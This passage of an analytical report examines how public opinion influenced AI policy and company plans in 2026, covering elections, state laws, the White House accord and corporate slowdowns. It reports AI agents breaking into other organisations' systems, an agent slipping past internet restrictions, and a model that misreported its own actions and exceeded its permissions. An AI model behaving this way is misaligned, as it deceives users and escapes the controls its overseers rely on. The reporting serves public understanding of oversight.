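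The Conversation's survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after accounting for their party, ideology and demographics. This could mean the issue won votes, or that people already leaning towards the Democrats took up the party's position. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with other Democrats in similar districts, to see which group improved more on the party's 2024 result.

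Politicians' behaviour before the election is stronger evidence that opinion had an effect. In 2025 Abbott said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, so the announcement was partly for show, but he probably would not have made it if voters had been indifferent. The Republican committee that supports Senate candidates also warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", so the party knew opinion had shifted and thought it mattered.

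This fits what both Burstein and Culpepper would predict for a prominent issue. It is much weaker evidence about rules for preventing extinction, which remain a technical subject that few candidates discussed. Legislators could satisfy many of these voters by protecting the local environment and keeping electricity bills down, without regulating the development of advanced AI.

Gilens and Page's theory is about policy rather than who wins elections, so the midterms can't test it yet. Voters elected Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws. But federal legislation has to pass both houses and survive a possible presidential veto, so it is easier for an industry to stop a bill than for the bill's supporters to pass it. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than the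 industry's money. If he is right, their votes on bills that few people follow should reflect that.

### Parliaments in other countries

Elected politicians elsewhere have mostly talked about AI as something to encourage. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to identify speeches about AI and work among 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. These speeches became more common but still made up less than 1% of all speeches in 2026. Of the policy responses speakers mentioned, 55.2% involved investing in AI or helping people and firms adopt it, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training, and 2.3% compensating workers.

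These speeches are weak evidence that legislators are out of step with the public or influenced by business. People in most of the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, but the speeches were about AI in the workplace, not catastrophic risk, and a politician can support both investment and strict safety rules. Culpepper would expect business to do well on a subject that takes up so little of parliament's time, but governments may also promote AI because they want economic growth, without any pressure from lobbyists.

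Radical-left parties most clearly supported restricting AI. Radical-right parties joined the mainstream right in favouring AI adoption, even though earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Voters who worry about AI may therefore support a party for other reasons and get a policy that favours adoption.

Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity, and opposition parties to describe it as a threat, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. American Democrats campaigned against data centres while out of power, so they may become friendlier to the industry if they win the presidency in 2028.

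## What governments have planned, and how far public opinion explains it

Many government plans for advanced AI are popular, but they may have other causes. Four questions help to show whether public opinion influenced a plan. Did opinion shift before the plan? Did the people behind it cite the public? Would an incident, expert advice, lobbying or rivalry with China explain the plan just as well? Does it deal with extinction, or with something else that voters worry about, such as electricity bills?

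It is rarely clear how far public opinion explains a government's plans. Politicians often cite voters to justify things they already wanted to do, and they seldom admit to changing course because of a poll. Still, a stated concern about voters is better evidence that public opinion influenced a plan than the plan's timing alone.

### Britain's summit and the first safety institutes

In June 2023, about a week after the Statement on AI Risk came out, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies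 that test such models.

Expert advice explains most of this. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and he quoted the Statement in a speech a week before the summit. But his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April, before the Statement came out. Sunak also wanted Britain to become the home of global AI safety regulation, which would have given it influence over an industry that American companies dominate.

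Sunak said in the same speech that AI brought new fears and that he would "address those fears head on", but he added that people did not need to lose sleep over losing control of AI. He was trying to reassure the public at least as much as to act on its wishes. There was little sign of public demand for action on extinction, since even a year later few British adults named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction.

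British policy later moved away from what people told pollsters they wanted. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The same week, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at a follow-up summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey in which 72% of British people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in their previous survey.

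The renamed institute kept preparing for much more capable systems. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, a subject few voters had heard of.

### California's SB 1047 and the duelling polls

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, then a state senator. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

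Supporters and opponents of the bill both had polls. The AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, told Californians that it would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. In late August, 70% were in favour and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that it would create a new regulatory agency, that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars, and that jobs could leave the state. In that poll, 28% were in favour and 46% against.

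Respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond what each poll told them, so their answers depended mostly on how the poll described it. The institute's wording was closer to the bill, which targeted the biggest developers rather than small start-ups, but it didn't mention any cost. Newsom could have cited a poll to support either signing or vetoing the bill.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He presented the public as people to protect, not as people who had asked for the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats had lobbied against it. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict this for a technical bill that few voters were following, although nobody can show that the lobbying was decisive.

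### The state laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The law doesn't require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it.

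Public support can't explain why SB 53 passed when SB 1047 did not, because supporters of both bills could point to favourable polls. The expert report and weaker industry opposition explain the difference much better.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that weakened the bill and brought it closer to California's law, then signed it in December. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, evidently thought voters would like it, since he later ran for Congress on AI safety. But a governor who was simply following polls would not have weakened it.

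In July 2026 Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The state's legislature normally finishes its main session at the end of May, so it had almost certainly passed the bill before the public learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in. The incident is therefore unlikely to have prompted the law. Public pressure may have helped, since Americans had become more likely to say that the government was doing too little about AI. But Illinois also had two other states' laws to copy, and legislators often borrow from each other without prompting from voters.

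These laws address catastrophes much smaller than extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that escapes its developer's control, so the law could help prevent the early stages of a larger catastrophe. A legislator could support the law without believing that extinction is possible.

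### The White House in September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the development of AI capabilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns.

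Donald Trump told reporters the next day that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. On 14 September Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres, lumping together people worried about extinction and people worried about local electricity supplies.

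David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening. He suspected that they were partly worried about lawsuits. That would give them a reason to want government rules that has nothing to do with voters, since a company that follows an official standard may find it easier to defend itself in court.

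Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press described the White House meeting as "aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). That is the agency's description, not Trump's, but the midterms were five weeks away and YouGov had just found Americans taking AI's risks more seriously.

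Incidents explain the content of the accord at least as well as public opinion does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord's wording on hacking with recent disclosures from three of the companies that signed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar test failures. Several of the executives had also been asking for more oversight, so Trump did not need polls to see that an agreement was possible.

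The most obvious concession to voters was about data centres. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes Trump's promise that AI companies would support the communities that host the centres: "They'll help with their schools, they'll help with their teachers."

### What the accord binds companies to do

The accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces nearly all of its wording. The companies made four commitments, which they call layers of controls and audits. On 3 December officials met company representatives and set dates for the commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

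| Commitment in the accord | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
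| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve.

None of this is legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that missed every deadline would not break any law by doing so. (A company that falsely told customers it had kept its promises might be in trouble under ordinary consumer protection law, though that would be true without the accord.)

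As written, the external audit is the most demanding commitment. Its value will depend on details the signatories left open, including who the auditors are and what they must test. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls, so auditors could have little to audit against in their first weeks.

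Much of the rest was not new. The Associated Press reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise, which might add some outside pressure, but the written commitments don't include one.

The signatories wrote that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and that the controls and audits would give people confidence in the technology. This is evidence that they were thinking about public opinion, but it doesn't show that opinion made the commitments stronger. The commitments carry no penalties, as we would expect if their main purpose were reassurance. The four commitments do not mention extinction or ask any company to slow down, although most Americans wanted a slowdown.

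The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This doesn't commit them to supporting any particular law, but it could help legislators who want to make audits compulsory, because six companies have already agreed that audits are critical to safety.

### Renaming AI

Hours after the meeting, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), instructing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the change as an attempt to improve negative public perceptions of AI. The order gives a different reason, that the old term no longer adequately describes what the technology can do. Trump told reporters he preferred the new term "because it's not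 artificial".

If the newspaper is right, public opinion influenced this plan, but the government responded by trying to change opinion instead of the policies people disliked. The new name is an odd choice for that purpose, because researchers use the same word when they warn about extinction. The order applies it to everything that federal law counts as artificial intelligence, including systems that are far from superhuman, so a voter could now find it in an official document about a tax office chatbot. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence will therefore have to define it carefully.

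### The task force and the November statements

On 4 October, less than a week after the White House meeting, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton gave the group 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. Counting from the announcement, the deadline would be the beginning of February 2027.

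Under its charter, the group is to review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, and to suggest ways of strengthening the federal response under existing powers, which closely fits the summer's events. Clayton himself cited rivalry as the reason, saying "The risk of not being first is high." The group is also supposed to deal with consumers and religious groups, so the White House had some interest in public opinion, but such outreach can just as easily be used to promote a policy as to develop it.

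After the Republicans lost Congress, Trump sounded more conciliatory. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI's risks were manageable and that guardrails would be acceptable (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he was also ready to work with Democrats on safeguards, provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

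Trump's November remark was probably to some extent a response to the election, but it was less of a change than it seems. On 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, he had told reporters that "we can put guardrails". A president who has just lost both chambers also has to talk about working with the other party. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

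Trump's tone therefore changed several times in ten weeks, but his policy hardly did. He favoured voluntary measures throughout and opposed anything that might slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Rivalry with China explains that consistency better than public opinion does, since most Americans wanted companies to face outside rules the whole time. Trump also said on the day of the accord that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, which ruled out a joint slowdown for the moment.

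### What the new Congress has announced

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and they began announcing AI plans within days of the election. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes bills on both AI systems and data centres. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats before the election, promised to protect consumers from rising energy costs. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector*, Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, plans to require independent experts to test leading AI models against formal safety standards and to make companies legally responsible for harm their systems cause.

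John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, was unusually open about his electoral motive for proposing a Senate committee on AI. He wrote to the candidates for party leader that Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election, which they could use to show Americans that they could deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety. He also admitted that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports both remarks.

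Committee politics may defeat the proposal. Some of the senators who will chair existing committees have not endorsed it, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, said that taking the issue away from committees like his made no sense. But Cruz also hoped that the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk". He represents Texas, where data centres were a much bigger election issue than catastrophe, so voters' concerns don't obviously explain why he chose those words.

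Some of the relevant bills are older than the election. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists an April bill that would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need, and a July proposal to make them disclose their energy and water use. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, introduced a bill on frontier AI in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Legislators had begun to work on data centres and frontier AI before the autumn's warnings, but local opposition to data centres was already growing by then.

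The bill that has moved fastest is about electricity and construction. On 9 November, six days after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would require the federal energy regulator to protect customers from costs created by data centres. The margin was above the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. However, the bill would also change how the federal government grants permits, so some senators may have voted for it to make construction easier and merely accepted the help for consumers.

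Frontier safety bills are harder to pass. Trump could veto them, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects a difficult fight. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, partly because Democrats could attach AI rules to budget or defence bills that have to pass. That tactic might work, but it would make the influence of public opinion harder to trace, because few voters follow what is in a defence bill.

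Other pressures on Congress don't depend on voters. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other House committee leaders responded to incidents by asking five AI companies to describe their security practices and disclose cases in which their systems had taken unintended actions. In early December, the Associated Press reported a new sense of urgency after hearings about whether powerful Nvidia chips might have reached China, a national security issue.

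### Senator Sanders and a ban on superintelligence

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Of the American plans discussed here, his most directly targets the systems that researchers associate with extinction. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support emerging for such bans and for mandatory kill switches, though it is judging interest in the idea rather than counting votes.

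Expert warnings and Sanders's own politics could explain the bill without public opinion. Prominent scientists had called for a prohibition on superintelligence in the open statement of October 2025, and Sanders has criticised the power of billionaires for decades. He could also cite public support, since most American adults in a Future of Life Institute poll wanted a pause on advanced AI. But his remark after the midterms that Congress was "way, way, way behind" in protecting the American people was about what people need, and only indirectly about what they want.

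Someone could consistently want a ban on superintelligence and still use chatbots, but polls about stopping "AI" don't show how many people distinguish between the two.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The proposal mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had little to do with extinction. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made such models famous.

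When the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, it described the law as a direct response to citizens' proposals from the Conference on the Future of Europe, a series of public debates and citizens' panels. Those proposals included keeping humans ultimately in control of AI. But the Conference published them in May 2022, after the Commission had drafted the law, so they can't have prompted the draft. They might have encouraged the Parliament's later amendments, although ChatGPT's sudden popularity is the simpler explanation for the new rules on general-purpose models.

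Experts brought loss of control into EU planning. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a July 2025 code of practice names four they should always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Independent specialists wrote the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners, and few Europeans would have known it was being drafted.

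In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, after businesses complained about cost and competitiveness. The following month, Germans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment tended to favor the opposite approach.

### China and the United Nations

Chinese officials have planned for loss of control over AI without any visible public campaign. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which official standards and internet bodies published in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The framework is guidance, not law. The government was also promoting rapid adoption of AI. A plan from August 2025 aims to have AI agents and similar products in use across more than 70% of key sectors by 2027.

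The limited evidence on Chinese opinion doesn't match this policy very well, since Chinese participants in the same experiment had no clear preference for safety and favoured national rules. Yet in July 2025 their government published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation to support it. Expert advice, the Communist Party's interest in control and competition with the United States for influence all explain that better. (People in China may also hesitate to tell a survey what they think of regulation.)

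United Nations member states agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can assess evidence but can't regulate anyone. It grew out of diplomatic negotiations and an expert advisory body's recommendations, and much of the discussion concerned giving poorer countries a say and a share of the benefits.

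A separate expert group went much further on AGI. Its 2025 report to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former assembly presidents, recommended an emergency session, an observatory to watch for AGI and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. The group based its case on what AGI might do rather than on public demand in any country. None of the recommendations binds a government.

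### A judgement on each case

"Documented" in the table means someone responsible for the plan linked it to what voters think. "Plausible" means the timing or the stated aims fit, but other causes would explain the plan about as well. "None shown" doesn't rule out influence that left no trace.

| Plan | Main rival explanation | Does it address extinction? | Influence of public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
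| British summit and safety institutes, 2023 | Expert warnings; national prestige | Partly | Plausible |
| British policy since 2024 | Economic growth; relations with Washington | Only in research | None shown |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Industry lobbying | The bill covered catastrophes | None shown |
| SB 53, 2025 | Expert report; weaker industry opposition | Loss of control, within a broader law | None shown |
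| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Imitation of other states | As SB 53 | Plausible |
| Sanders's proposed ban, 2026 | Expert warnings; the senator's own politics | Yes | Plausible |
| White House accord, 2026 | Incidents; executives' own requests | Not by name | Plausible |
| Order renaming AI, 2026 | Trump's taste in names | No | Plausible |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Rivalry with China; incidents | Not by name | None shown |
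| Democrats' agenda for 2027 | Incidents; national security | A little; energy costs come first | Documented |
| EU AI Act | Drafted before the citizens' proposals; ChatGPT | Loss of control, in the code of practice | Plausible, for the amendments only |
| Chinese and UN plans | Expert advice; diplomacy | Partly | None shown |

The judgement on the Democrats' agenda rests mostly on Hickenlooper's letters and the promises about energy costs, so it concerns why the party made AI a priority, not any particular safety rule. Congress could still act on electricity costs without regulating advanced models. If it makes testing compulsory over Trump's objections, and members who voted for the law say they feared their constituents, the evidence that public opinion affects planning for catastrophic risk will be much stronger.

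## What AI companies and other organisations have planned

Public opinion affects companies when it loses them money, staff or permission to build, and outsiders rarely see those losses. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or cancelled important work. They attributed most of these decisions to safety tests, incidents and the speed of AI progress, and mentioned the public mainly when asking for regulation or warning investors.

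### How public opinion can reach a company

There is no clear case of customers leaving an AI company because they feared extinction. Anthropic sells mostly to other companies, and *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June their complaint was cost. Anthropic does worry about its reputation with customers, but because of a dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute.

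Staff have more leverage, because few people can train frontier models. In the best documented case, Greg Brockman backed out of a further donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. It is less clear whether resignations affect how companies develop AI. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic shortly before Jacob Coxon did, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" and that he would work on independent evaluations instead (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators in, though Dario Amodei gave other reasons for the promise. There seems to be no documented case of enough recruits turning down jobs to change a company's plans.

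Investors might avoid a company that the public fears. On the weekend of 12 September, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was pausing its plans to sell shares to the public. Barmann (2026), in *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*, connects the pause to that week's warnings, but this is Barmann's own inference. Investors can also discourage caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warns that shareholders may be angry if Anthropic's caution lets competitors beat it.

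Two lawsuits aim to restrict what companies may build or release. In one, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and has asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Uthmeier's office is elected, so he had a reason to care what voters thought, but that doesn't show public opinion prompted the case.

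On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reports. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. They probably have little chance of winning, because these laws are better known for cases about misleading advertising, and using them to stop an industry's research would be unusual.

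Local opposition to data centres is the most direct way the public can affect companies' plans, since a company can't build without permits and electricity. November's local votes went almost entirely against the industry. Anthropic has told investors that better-organised opposition could make it harder to secure computing power, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The White House accord was accompanied by a promise to support host communities, which responds to the same ordinary complaints about noise, water and electricity bills.

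Regulation changes what companies write down. OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. But nothing shows that public opinion led to either set of rules, so the framework is weak evidence that the public influenced OpenAI.

### Amodei's call to slow down

OpenAI was already slowing down before the September warnings. Its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety framework. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest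 planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra anyway, 16 days after the statement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 12 September, was more ambitious. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wants every frontier developer to act as if that incident had happened to it.

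The plan has three parts:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

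Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He doesn't propose halting training. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

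Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. He said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, which suggests that Coxon's resignation did not prompt the discussion there. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" and shared one of his own posts from 2023, but he did not commit his company to anything in either reply quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

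Amodei does write that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for debate. He is arguing for giving the public more influence, which isn't evidence that public pressure had changed his mind.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. At the end of the month, it emerged that OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models.

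Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to make an agent persistent without letting it exceed its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

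Altman treated the cancellation of Astra 6.1 as a normal product decision, because the model would not have been good for users. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports this and praises OpenAI for being open about the problem. OpenAI probably lost less by the decision than it sounds, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train the same underlying model further.

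OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It described isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and adding safeguards against misuse before the public gets access. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned.

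### Proposed limits on superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

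They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that appear in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N). A model that gave each of those words a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity has problems as a basis for rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

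A few hours earlier, Amodei had proposed laws under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two plans and notes that OpenAI's doesn't specify who would verify compliance. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they propose no way for the public to do so.

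thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are preparing for systems much more dangerous than today's, but a body founded by three competitors may be reluctant to set standards that any of them would fail.

### Safety tests or public trust?

| Decision or proposal (2026) | Reason the company gave | What it prepares for |
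|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows training, August | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's possible hacking ability | Catastrophe, especially cyberattacks |
| OpenAI backs mandatory federal safety rules, 9 September | Faster AI progress; people won't adopt technology they don't trust | Mostly catastrophe |
| Anthropic promises access for evaluators, 12 September | AI speeding up its own development; Hugging Face break-in | Loss of control |
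| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | An agent got past its internet restrictions | Loss of control |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failed its own alignment tests | Agents that mislead users or exceed their instructions |
| Anthropic delays training of its next model by at least six weeks, reported by 1 December | Says only that it decided independently of any incidents | Unclear |

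OpenAI's policy paper of 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), contains the clearest appeal to public trust. Lehane, writing for the company, says that a technical lead will matter little if people, institutions and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to a jump in AI's capabilities. One bill would protect children who use companion chatbots, a common complaint from parents. Another would require companies that produce synthetic genes to screen for biological threats.

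OpenAI's own tests explain its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra better than public alarm does. The company kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and few members of the public could have known that the newer model behaved worse. Still, a company's stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because it would rather say that it followed its own tests than that it gave in to critics.

Public opinion may better explain why OpenAI discussed the cancellation so openly. The news came out just before the White House accord was signed, when a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. The announcement would once have embarrassed OpenAI, but now it could show that the company was being careful.

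### What Anthropic told investors

In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file an S-1, a document that sets out what could go wrong. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 are about risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern.

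Several other risks in the filing depend on what the public thinks:

- A serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.
- Controversy over data centres' use of land, water and power could lead to new rules or charges. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that changing attitudes could affect access to electricity and water.
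- If people thought that a model was manipulating them, lawsuits and damage to Anthropic's reputation could follow, whether or not anyone came to harm.
- If many people came to believe that AI was sentient, public pressure might restrict how Anthropic operates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes both this risk and the one about manipulation.
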